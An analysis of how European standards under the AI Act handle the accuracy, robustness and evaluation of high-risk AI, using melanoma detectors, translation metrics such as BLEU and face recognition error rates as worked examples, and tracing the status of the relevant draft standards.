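Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see good reasons to report the metrics separately, so that deployers and inspectors can see each type of error. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for particular groups of people but does not expressly require a provider to report its metrics separately. Separate reporting still involves a value judgement, because the provider needs a threshold for each metric and can be strict about one and lenient about another.

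#### Measuring on the right people

A test set is data that developers hold back from training to see how the software performs on new cases. Suppose the company tests Detector A on 1,000 photographs, half of which show melanomas. It finds 450 of the 500 melanomas and raises 25 false alarms, so 95% of its alarms are right. In the population of 100,000, only 3.5% of its alarms are right, because melanoma is much rarer there than in the test set. If the company declared the 95% in its instructions for use, it would be reporting a real result, but one of little help to users judging their own alarms.

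The average can also be high when the software works badly for one group. If 20 of the 200 melanomas are in people with dark skin and Detector A finds only 10 of those, it can find 170 of the other 180 and still have an overall sensitivity of 90%. Developers try to prevent this by giving the test set the same proportions of, for example, women and older people as the full data. But a test set can have the right shares of women and Black patients and still include hardly any Black women, and matching several characteristics at once takes a lot of data.

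Small samples also make the result uncertain. If a detector finds 180 of 200 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 85% to 93%. If it finds 18 of 20 in a smaller group, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Developers can estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, or drawing many new samples from the same test data and measuring how much the score varies.

How the developers divide the photographs between training and test data also matters. When several come from the same patient, it can be better to keep them all together, because the test result is then more informative about how the software will perform on new patients.

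#### Setting the threshold

The obvious comparison is with a human doing the same job, but that could be an average dermatologist or the best one. The accuracy required depends largely on what the software is for. In one of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' scenarios, a hospital uses it to replace dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, and it would have to do better than the dermatologists. In another, it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, and lower accuracy may be enough. A service that did not exist before has nothing to be compared with, so the provider has to judge directly how much harm is acceptable.

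If the threshold is a sensitivity of 88%, Detector A's measured 90% meets it, but the lower end of its uncertainty interval, 85%, does not. The provider has to decide which figure must meet the threshold, and should do so before it sees the result.

Each of these decisions harms different people. The 20 people whose melanomas Detector A misses may go without treatment while the cancer spreads. The 4,990 people with false alarms face anxious weeks and unnecessary examinations, which make other patients wait longer for appointments. Switching to Detector B would spare 3,992 people a false alarm but leave 20 more with an undetected cancer. The company making the choice suffers neither harm directly, so there is a good case for requiring it to write down its reasons.

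The request's definition of accuracy excludes the program that always outputs "no", but the definition does not help an authority choose between Detectors A and B, because both can perform the task to some degree.

### Robustness

Robustness raises the same choices for the photographs people will take in poor light and with old phones. If blurred pictures reduced Detector A's sensitivity to 75%, it would find 150 of the 200 melanomas instead of 180. Someone has to decide how blurred the test photographs should be and how large a drop in sensitivity is tolerable.

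The most developed technical work is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview of existing assessment methods. Part 2 covers formal methods, in which assessors try to prove mathematically that no disturbance within a given range can change the output. Part 3 covers statistical methods, in which assessors test a large sample of possible inputs and estimate how often the system fails. According to ISO/IEC, statistical methods allow "a wide exploration" of the possible inputs and can reinforce any other assessment. ETUC reported that the final ballot on Part 3 ran until 27 April 2026.

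None of these documents gives a provider a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and they leave the choice of disturbances and the tolerable loss largely to whoever runs the test. A harmonised standard could build on them, as suggested in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the JRC, the Commission's research service. The JRC doubted that standards could prescribe a way of measuring robustness for every system. It wanted them to set criteria for choosing robustness measures and to specify the conditions under which providers test those measures.

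### From one draft to five

JTC 21 first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" covering accuracy, robustness, logging, transparency and human oversight. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from a project that supports European participation in standardisation, lists all five under that title. The committee then split the framework into two parts, the second of which (draft prEN 18229-2) covered accuracy and robustness.

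That draft seemed close to public enquiry at the start of 2026. Its editor had answered the experts' comments in December, and the working group settled the remaining disputes on 28 and 30 January. According to ETUC, the group's final version was due to go to the Commission around February, before the enquiry.

The draft did not reach enquiry in that form. On 11 March the Serbian standards body, ISS, registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (*AI trustworthiness framework*). By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and Part 3 as "Human oversight", and its list of major projects omitted accuracy and robustness. Both reappeared as separate projects on 4 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, registers accuracy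 as Part 4, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5.

The current numbering is therefore:

- prEN 18229-1: logging;
- prEN 18229-2: transparency;
- prEN 18229-3: human oversight;
- prEN 18229-4: accuracy;
- prEN 18229-5: robustness.

Anyone looking for the accuracy standard can easily find the wrong document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the old number, as does a robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guide offers non-binding advice until the harmonised standards arrive. An entry at DIN is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" and gives a draft date of January 2027, but its summary describes a standard on transparency, so the date almost certainly belongs to the transparency standard.

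The split lets the other parts proceed without waiting for accuracy. The logging part went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*, and DIN lists a draft on human oversight dated September. For accuracy, DIN lists a project start date but no draft or expected publication date. The working group had a complete text in January, so it does not have to start over, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that text survives because drafts are confidential until the enquiry.

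In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC aimed to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The accuracy standard will almost certainly miss that target. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the enquiry for the accuracy standard would have to open by 18 December 2026 for the standard to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. EN 18286 failed its enquiry vote, so a draft that passes its vote could move faster. Even so, providers of recruitment software should probably plan to comply without an accuracy standard. Makers of AI medical devices have until August 2028, so they are more likely to have one in time.

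The request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission has already replaced it once, when CEN and CENELEC fell behind, and will probably need to extend or replace it again for them to finish the accuracy standard under a valid request.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law would let companies use interim outputs to support conformity while a standard is unfinished, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the Parliament and the member states agree to the proposal, a late draft of the accuracy standard might have some legal use before citation.

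### Will the standard set a pass mark?

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that the accuracy standard will regulate procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act. Their reasons are that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, the uses of AI are very diverse, and experts in most fields do not agree on acceptable error rates. Existing international standards on software testing and machine learning already concentrate on procedure.

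Public information about Part 4 supports the prediction. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives Part 4's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy, "not specific to any particular sector". A document that covers both recruitment software and melanoma detectors can hardly set the same minimum sensitivity for them. The JRC also thought it might be impossible for standards to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. In its view, standards should mainly set general requirements that make providers show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate and effective.

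The European Commission's request leaves more room for numerical accuracy levels than the prediction suggests. The Commission asks for specifications "ensuring" an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves most of that task to providers, who must select, declare and measure their own metrics and levels. But it also asks the standards bodies to establish, "where justified", metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain types of system. A pass mark for one narrow use would therefore be within its instructions. JTC 21's separate projects on evaluating language and computer vision systems could go into more such detail than a general standard.

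The Commission also has to accept the standard. Its checklist rules out arbitrary choices, and letting providers set their own thresholds comes close to one. The Commission did cite EN 18286, which gives providers that freedom, but EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a management system. The same approach is harder to justify under Article 15, which requires a result.

The prediction is probably right, although nobody outside the process can confirm it until the enquiry opens. A procedural standard could still be demanding. It could require a provider to report sensitivity and specificity separately, give a confidence interval for each, test on data in which the disease is as rare as it is among the intended users, and fix the threshold before the test. The first of these rules would expose the program that always answers "no", because its sensitivity is zero.

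There is a strong case for letting providers set the figure itself. Suppose the standard required at least half of all alarms to be right. Detector A would fall far short among the general public, where only one in 500 users has a melanoma. It would pass in a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has one, because it would find 90 melanomas per 1,000 patients and raise 45 false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms would be right. The provider could claim the presumption of conformity for the clinic but not for the general public, although the public might have more to gain from the software.

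Fixed figures also become outdated, and the committee would have to publish a new edition of the standard to change one. Setting a figure can also mean deciding how many missed cancers a society should tolerate. That is a political question, and a private committee whose members the public cannot identify is poorly suited to settle it.

That last argument also applies to providers, which have even less of a mandate than JTC 21 to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable, and which earn money from the answer. Small firms may also prefer a clear number to a long justification that an authority could later reject. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds "cannot work". That is convincing for high-risk AI as a whole, but less so for a single use. A minimum sensitivity for melanoma apps sold to the general public would not have to suit recruitment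 software, and doctors and patients could help set it.

The legal effect of a procedural standard will depend partly on the annex that sets out what it covers. If the annex excludes the choice of threshold, the presumption of conformity will apply to how a provider tested its software, and the provider will still have to justify its threshold. If the annex lists all of Article 15(1) as covered, an authority that objects to 20 missed melanomas in 200 will have to prove that the error rate is too high.

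## From language research to a standard for evaluation

A provider that must choose its own accuracy metrics for language software will probably draw mainly on ISO/IEC 23282, a draft international standard on evaluating natural language processing systems. These are programs that analyse or produce human language, such as translators, speech recognisers and chatbots. Researchers have measured such programs for decades, and the draft turns many of their metrics into instructions that different laboratories can follow in the same way.

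According to DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026), the draft defines evaluation methods and gives guidance on selecting, implementing and interpreting them. It also sets requirements for calculating the metrics and for the technical resources a test needs. A joint working group of two international committees, one on AI and one on language and terminology, shares responsibility for the draft with JTC 21's Working Group 3. The public enquiry in Germany ran from 4 September to 4 November 2026, according to DIN.

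### The task comes before the metric

James Davenport points out in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (2025) that standards need agreed tasks as well as metrics, because the Commission defines accuracy as the ability to perform a task. He convenes Working Group 3 but was giving his personal views.

A companion document, ISO/IEC 23281, *Overview of AI tasks and functionalities related to natural language processing*, describes the tasks, including competing names and variants of the same task and how differences between languages affect it. Such differences can affect what a score means. "Language identification" may mean identifying the language of a typed sentence, a recording, a video of sign language or a street sign in a photograph, and a good result on one is little evidence of how a system will do on the others. Someone also has to decide whether Flemish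 and Dutch count as one language or two.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Natural Language Processing* (2024), slides from the international AI committee, presents the tasks in 23281 as the foundation for the evaluation methods in 23282. In DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), the evaluation draft's table of contents lists nearly 70 tasks, from finding the end of a sentence to writing computer code.

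Sorting job applications into suitable and unsuitable is a categorisation task, for which the draft lists statistical accuracy, precision, recall (another name for sensitivity) and the F1 score. The list includes the metric behind the recruitment company's 94%, but it also includes recall, which would show that the software missed 40% of suitable applicants.

### How BLEU scores a dangerous translation

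Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many correct translations. For years researchers relied mainly on BLEU, which compares a program's output with a reference translation, normally written by a person. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for word pairs and longer sequences. The score is the geometric mean of these shares, reduced if the output is shorter than the reference. People usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

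Suppose the reference translation is "the patient should not take this drug". One program drops the "not", while another translates the sentence correctly in slightly different words.

| | "the patient should take this drug" | "the patient must not take this medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 6 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Matching word pairs | 4 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Matching three-word sequences | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
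| Matching four-word sequences | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Reduction for short output | 15% | none |
| BLEU, sequences of up to two words | 76 | 60 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to three words | 62 | 41 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to four words | 0 | 0 |

The translation that reverses the doctor's advice scores higher than the correct one when the metric counts sequences of up to two or three words. At the most common setting, up to four words, both score zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Some software adds a small correction to avoid such zeros, which produces a different score.

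BLEU works better on large collections of text because a good translation that happens to score badly has less effect on the overall score, but this also makes a dangerous mistranslation easier to miss. If a program translated 1,000 seven-word sentences perfectly except for dropping the "not" from 20 of them, its overall BLEU score would be about 99.

This is tolerable in research, where people mostly use BLEU to compare programs on the same texts. If one program scores five points more than another, it is probably better, even if nobody can say exactly what the points mean. An authority, however, has to decide whether a particular program is good enough for patients, and it may have no other program to compare it with.

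### What the draft adds to the formula

A rule requiring "a BLEU score of at least 70" would not even be clear. The translation without "not" would pass if the longest sequence were two words and fail if it were three. In the version of 23282 that Davenport presented in September 2025, anyone using BLEU must state the maximum sequence length and how they combined the scores of individual sentences. They must also report, among other things:

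- how many reference translations they used for each sentence;
- whether capital letters count;
- how they split the text into words;
- whether they ignored punctuation or reduced words to their stems.

Davenport's slide on these rules cites a 2018 paper by the translation researcher Matt Post, who called on fellow researchers to report BLEU scores clearly. The draft would require the same of anyone who claims to follow it. An authority could then repeat the recruitment company's or a translation company's calculation and expect the same number.

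The draft also explains how to interpret the score. People usually don't recognize output scoring below 10 as a translation, and they usually consider output scoring above 40 high quality. News translations typically score between 30 and 45 in languages with plenty of data. Scores are usually lower for languages with rich morphology, such as Finnish, in which word endings carry much of the grammar, even when readers find the translation just as good.

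The ranges are useful for spotting an implausible result, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a medical translation is safe. If a compliance department adopted 40 as its acceptance threshold, it would penalise Finnish translations for the language's grammar, and the program that gives 20 patients the opposite of their doctor's advice would pass with more than double the required score.

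### What researchers use besides BLEU

The September 2026 draft lists several alternatives. METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms, so "medicine" can match "drug" in the reference. ROUGE, developed for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference the output covers. BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model assigns to words. COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. In research comparisons, learned metrics such as COMET have generally matched human ratings more closely than BLEU has, and many translation researchers now prefer them.

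The newer metrics have disadvantages as legal evidence. A company can explain a BLEU score by counting words on paper, but a COMET score comes from a large neural network, and a different version may give a different score. The newer metrics agree better with human ratings on average, but they may not penalize every missing "not".

The draft therefore includes human evaluation and criteria for classifying errors. For instructions to patients, these are probably more useful than any automatic score. A reviewer who counted reversed instructions would report 20 in 1,000 sentences, and a doctor could judge that figure without knowing what BLEU is. But reviewers cost money and can disagree, which is why developers sought automatic metrics.

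### Test texts that nobody has seen

Davenport compares language tests with seat belt tests, for which a standard can state the force a buckle must withstand. Publishing that force does no harm, since a manufacturer can pass only by making a strong buckle. But if a standard printed the sentences for a translation test, developers could train their programs on them. Davenport mentions the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers programmed cars to recognise the official test.

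The draft therefore mainly standardises methods for scoring a benchmark. Its table of contents lists no particular dataset, and the requirements for test data and computing resources share a single page. Providers still have to find suitable texts that their programs have not already processed.

They also have to decide how much text is enough. Davenport can tell English from French with five words, but telling American from British English takes far more. The working group did not know how long the samples for such a test should be, and Davenport asked for suggestions in his slides.

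### The parallel draft on images

JTC 21 is writing a similar standard for computer vision, which covers software that interprets or produces images. The draft, prEN 18281, is contained in CEN's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* and went to enquiry on 19 March 2026. Its catalogue entry gives March 2027 as the publication date. The draft describes about 40 automatic metrics and matches them to tasks from another draft, prEN 18288. CEN's *Taxonomy of AI tasks in computer vision* (2026) summarises prEN 18288.

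The vision draft warns that a single universal metric would give "misleading or even meaningless results". Besides listing formulas, it explains how to apply them. If one class of images is much rarer than another and the metric is sensitive to this, users must correct for it, for example by using balanced accuracy or averaging the results for each class.

This rule would expose the melanoma program that always answers "no", but it would not settle which of the two real detectors is better. Detector A scores higher on balanced accuracy, but Detector B scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.52, if the company averages the F1 scores for the two classes. Both corrections appear to be allowed, so a company could pick the one that favours its product.

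CEN's text also describes its metrics as "point-in-time measurements", which do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in use. A provider would need other evidence to show that a system performs consistently throughout its life, as the Act requires.

### Citation or support?

None of these documents currently gives a provider a presumption of conformity. The language task overview, 23281, is not suited to doing so because it is a technical report, and technical reports contain no requirements for a provider to comply with.

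It is less clear whether the two evaluation standards are meant to become harmonised standards. According to its foreword, JTC 21 prepared prEN 18281 under a Commission request. StandICT.eu's profile *Lauriane Aufrant* describes the researcher's work on the language and vision drafts as a contribution to harmonised standards for the Act. But ETUC notes that a standard needs an annex linking its clauses to the law before the Commission can cite it, and neither draft's contents list shows one. The catalogue marks prEN 18281 "Not Harmonized", but that is true of any standard before citation.

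The language and vision documents will most likely support the accuracy standard without being cited themselves. Davenport's talk also supports this view, since it describes a separate, multi-part standard as the one intended for citation and treats these two documents as sources of tasks and metrics. JTC 21 could still add the missing annexes.

A supporting standard can still have legal effects. If the accuracy standard makes parts of 23282 compulsory by reference, a provider will have to follow those parts to earn the presumption. The rules on reporting BLEU settings would then have legal effect, but the accuracy standard or the provider would still have to set the threshold. If the accuracy standard lists 23282 only as further reading, providers can ignore it.

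The form of the reference also affects how easily a metric can be replaced. A provider can switch between the metrics in 23282 without waiting for a revision, but adding a metric requires a new edition. If the accuracy standard cites 23282 by date, the old edition continues to apply until JTC 21 updates the reference. Cross-references can become outdated even before a standard is published. The enquiry draft of prEN 18281 cites prEN 18229-2 for robustness, but that number now belongs to the transparency standard.

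### What public laboratories contribute

Much of the knowledge in these drafts comes from shared evaluation campaigns. The organisers give every research team the same unseen texts and score all the results in the same way. The campaigns produce reference data that others can reuse, and researchers learn which metrics fail. Graham's *Assessing Natural Language Processing*, a chapter published by the OECD, describes methods for making such comparisons fair and repeatable, including comparisons with human performance.

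The programme of the STAND workshop in Paris shows how this experience reaches a standards committee. Post spoke about setting parameters for metrics, and other participants discussed how to standardise definitions, scoring scripts and collections of text. The next day the European committee met to prepare contributions to 23282 and 23281, and workshop participants could stay and take part.

Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, mainly contributes people. Lauriane Aufrant coordinates its standardisation work on information technology, according to AI Standards Hub's *Lauriane Aufrant*. She has also headed the French delegation to JTC 21, as ERCIM News reports, and led the committee's project on language processing, according to Underline's *Lauriane Aufrant*. Aufrant's *CEN-CENELEC JTC 21* (2023) describes how the committee came to see language processing as a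 field that needs its own tools, criteria and good practices.

Aufrant acknowledges a common fear that having many standards will burden small companies, but replies that gaps in the standards are also a problem, because a small company whose product falls into one may be unable to show that it complies. This is a good argument for detailed documents on language and vision, provided small companies can afford to buy and apply them.

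Experts who can write such documents are scarce. According to ETUC, Commission representatives in November 2025 blamed the delays to the AI Act standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Aufrant has worked on both language documents and both vision documents, and has contributed to drafts on other subjects. Public institutes can pay researchers to do this work when companies see no immediate profit in it, but the work then depends heavily on a few people.

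LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, works mainly on testing. AgrifoodTEF's *Laboratory of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (LE.IA)* describes LNE's facilities for evaluating smart cameras, assistance robots and other AI systems. LNE also coordinates the French partners in three of the EU's four testing and experimentation facilities, those for health, farming and food, and smart cities. The fourth covers manufacturing.

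### Testing for developers and testing for authorities

The testing and experimentation facilities are networks of sites where developers can test AI products under realistic conditions. The European Commission and the member states have put more than €220 million into them. A small company with a working prototype can get a discount on simulations, physical trials or help with planning an evaluation. LNE says these services are also meant to prepare small firms for the AI Act.

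A company can put the resulting report in its technical documentation, but the report creates no presumption of conformity. Authorities are not obliged to take account of the report, even if it comes from a well-known laboratory, unless that laboratory is an accredited conformity assessment body.

Article 84 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These test AI systems at the request of market surveillance authorities or the Commission, develop new methods of analysis, and give independent technical advice. An authority that doubted the recruitment company's 94% could ask one of them to test the software on different job applications, and use the result as evidence in its investigation.

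In February 2024 the Commission opened a call for a €1.5 million pilot project to prepare these structures, according to EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024). Ideal-ist lists expected results including a validated set of test procedures and training material for authorities. The budget covers only a pilot, so it can't be compared directly with the €220 million for developers. Still, an authority that has to challenge a company's figures will need laboratories at least as capable as the ones that helped produce them.

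Europe has few such laboratories, and some may want to do both jobs. The Commission would then have to ensure that a laboratory does not investigate a system it has helped the manufacturer test.

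## Biometric identification: when a standard changes who checks

For most high-risk systems, a cited standard affects only how much legal weight the provider's own evidence carries. For the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, it also affects whether anyone outside the company examines that evidence before sale. Biometric systems analyse physical or behavioural characteristics such as a person's face, voice or walk. Point 1 covers remote identification, which establishes who people are without their active involvement, and software that infers emotions or sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. It excludes software that only verifies a claimed identity, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

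### When a provider may assess its own system

Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications can choose between self-assessment and a notified body. According to the article's text, which the European Commission reproduces, the provider must use a notified body if:

- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
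- common specifications fill the gap but the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

The adopted *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) did not change this rule. It replaces only paragraph 3 of the article, which covers AI in regulated products. The new paragraph adds that a system covered by both product law and Annex III goes through the product law's procedure, so emotion recognition software that is also a medical device would follow the rules for medical devices.

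Annex VII of the Act gives a notified body access to the training and test data, and the body must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Under self-assessment, nobody outside the company has these powers until an authority investigates after sale.

Providers can normally choose any notified body, but if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This rule for the most sensitive uses applies only when the system needs an outside assessment, so a company that fully applies the standards can assess its own police software.

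Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that once standards covered biometric systems, the Act might never require providers to use the notified bodies it creates. The final rule still allows that outcome. But the standards are late, so no provider can yet use the exemption to avoid a notified body.

### Which standards are missing

Self-assessment depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The only cited standard, EN 18286, mainly concerns Article 17.

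| Requirement | Standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft dated May 2026 |
| Data (Article 10) | Separate JTC 21 projects | Not cited |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | EN 18286 | Cited, but covers only part of the article |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened in May 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft expected in January 2027 |
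| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Draft dated September 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | No public draft |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft dated mid-2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) are drafts, so providers cannot rely on them yet. The accuracy standard, where biometric tests would matter most, is the furthest behind.

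Article 43(1) leaves some room to argue that a provider need not apply standards covering every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. It refers only to a provider that "has applied harmonised standards" in demonstrating compliance with those requirements, whereas paragraph 3, on regulated products, expressly demands standards "covering all requirements". Authorities are still unlikely to accept that EN 18286, which covers part of Article 11, is enough, because that reading would let a company skip the outside check on accuracy by following a standard on paperwork.

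There is already an international standard for remote identification, ISO/IEC 9868 (ISO/IEC, 2025), whose introduction presents it as a response to the AI Act. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 9868:2025* records that the scope first proposed for it included suitable training and test data and automatic logs, both of which the Act also requires. But JTC 21 did not write the standard, and the Commission has not cited it. One of its notes also follows the draft Act, giving "user" as the Act's term for what the standard calls the "biometric system owner", where the final Act has "deployer". Providers can use the standard as a source of good practice, but following it does not entitle them to self-assess.

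### Two tasks and four error rates

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a set level, called the match threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can compare one photograph with a single other photograph or with a whole database, called a gallery.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US standards institute, defines an error rate for each way of going wrong:

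| Task | Wrong match | Missed match |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two photographs | **False match rate:** share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold | **False non-match rate:** share of comparisons of the same person that fall below it |
| Searching a gallery | **False positive identification rate:** share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone | **False negative identification rate:** share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them |

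Raising the match threshold reduces wrong matches but increases missed ones. Similarity scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold of 0.6 in one product cannot be compared with 0.6 in another. Comparing products therefore requires setting their thresholds to give the same rate of one error, then measuring the rate of the other.

The definitions come from ISO/IEC 19795, a series of standards on testing biometric performance. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, a working group of the international biometrics committee develops the series. Part 1 sets out the general principles. Part 2 covers technology evaluations, which run software on stored images, and scenario evaluations, which test a complete system on volunteers in a simulated setting. Part 6 covers tests of systems in actual use, and Part 10 covers differences between demographic groups.

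This gives biometrics a firmer basis than most high-risk uses. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, whereas recruiters can disagree about whether an applicant was suitable. The series standardises how to measure and report errors, but whoever buys or regulates the system decides what error rate is tolerable.

### Sealed photographs and repeated rounds

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation uses these metrics. Developers from any country can submit software free of charge, and NIST does not need to know how it works. NIST runs the software on photographs that the developers never see and publishes the results. A company therefore cannot train on the test photographs or leave out a bad result, as it could if it ran its own test.

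The evaluation is continuous, and new submissions regularly change the rankings. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people while returning a wrong person in 0.1% of searches for people not in the gallery. In August 2026, the French developer IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the gallery search test and said it had cut errors in a test comparing visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

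Rankings also depend on the types of photographs being compared. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one developer's software placed 178th when comparing visa photographs with border photographs, but 131st when comparing border photographs with images from kiosks. An announcement that mentions only the better ranking would be accurate but not very informative.

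Patrick Grother (2026) states in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's work, that NIST's benchmarks are not a certification. They have no special status in EU law either, so a NIST result in the technical documentation only supports the provider's own claim. IDEMIA, however, tells customers in its announcement that its fairness results let them be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. A ranking cannot establish compliance, because the AI Act also requires logs, human oversight and risk management, which NIST does not test.

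A harmonised standard could give such results more weight by requiring an independent test under ISO/IEC 19795. Specifying the method would be wiser than naming NIST's evaluation, because laboratories could then replace their test photographs when they become too easy, and the standard would still work if NIST, a US agency, changed or ended its programme.

### One false match in a million

Suppose a company's software has a false match rate of one in a million. A search makes many comparisons, and each could produce a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

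| People in the gallery | Probability of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% |

To bring the figure for a million people back to 1%, the company would have to raise the match threshold until the false match rate fell to about one in 100 million. The software would then miss more of the people it was supposed to find.

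Real comparisons are not fully independent, because twins and siblings resemble each other. Grother notes that twins, triplets and other multiples made up about 3.2% of US births in 2022. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that the formula does not fit some search programs, which do more than compare the photographs one by one. Testers have to measure those programs directly on a gallery of realistic size, and NIST's largest gallery holds 12 million people.

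A false positive identification rate of 63% may be tolerable in one use, while a rate of 1% may be too high in another. Suppose a football stadium checks 50,000 spectators at each match against a list of 10,000 banned people. At a rate of 1%, the software would wrongly flag about 500 spectators per match if none of them were on the list. At a rate of 63%, a police unit that searches a database of a million for 100 unknown people a year would get a wrong candidate in about 63 searches if none of those people were in it. Trained examiners could check those 63 results carefully, while stewards at a turnstile have a few seconds for each of the 500.

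A pass mark of 5% would accept the stadium system and reject the police search. Examiners review the police results, but that doesn't necessarily make the police search safer, because a mistake they miss can lead to an arrest. The metric is sound in both cases, but the acceptable value depends on how many searches people run, who reviews the results and what happens to someone the software wrongly picks out.

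### Error rates for different groups

An overall rate can hide large differences between groups. In 2019 NIST published a study of nearly 200 algorithms, using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. The study measured these differences in gallery searches for the first time. NIST now publishes results by group for newly submitted algorithms.

The current gallery test covers women and men from four regions, using country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. In NIST's examples, the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women with one algorithm, and at most three times as high with another. NIST also cites a rate for West African women about 19 times the East European one.

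Part of the difference comes from the makeup of the gallery. It contains 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women, and a larger group offers more chances of a wrong match. If most wrong matches fall within the same group, group size accounts for a factor of about 3.4, which leaves a roughly 60-fold difference. The gallery contains only 10,675 West African women, so on the same assumption the factor of 19 understates the difference per comparison, which would be nearer 50.

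Grother shows the same problem in comparisons of two photographs. One algorithm's false match rate at a fixed threshold ranged from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550 for men aged 20 to 35, depending on where they were born. By the formula above, a search in a gallery of 1,000 men from the same region would produce a false match about 4% of the time at the lowest rate and 48% at the highest.

NIST attributes many missed matches to poor images, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. Better photographs do not fully solve the problem, because false matches also occur with excellent ones. One possible cause of these false matches is that the training data contained too few people from a group. A deployer cannot easily correct the difference between groups with the match threshold, because a system normally applies one threshold to everybody.

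Part 10 of ISO/IEC 19795 requires testers to summarise the differences between groups in two ways. The first is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which here measures how unevenly errors fall across the groups. The second is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If three groups have false match rates of 1, 10 and 100 in a million, the geometric mean is 10 in a million, so the result is 100 divided by 10, or 10. Neither number shows which group has the highest error rate, so an authority would also need each group's rate.

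### From visa photographs to shops and police work

Grother considers face search reliable only when the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, and the stored photograph is not too old. The image must also not have been manipulated, and its quality must stay within what he calls the "capture envelope", which limits blur, shadow, head angle and other factors.

Outside these limits, software can match strangers as well as miss people. Very small images can produce high similarity scores between different people, and both kinds of error increase when a face is turned to the side. A match threshold that works on visa photographs may therefore produce many more false matches on footage from a ceiling camera. NIST's tests are more informative about airports, because they include real border photographs, but they do not measure what an officer does with a result.

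The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The software had misidentified her, and the police failed to notice that the suspect in the surveillance footage was plainly not pregnant.

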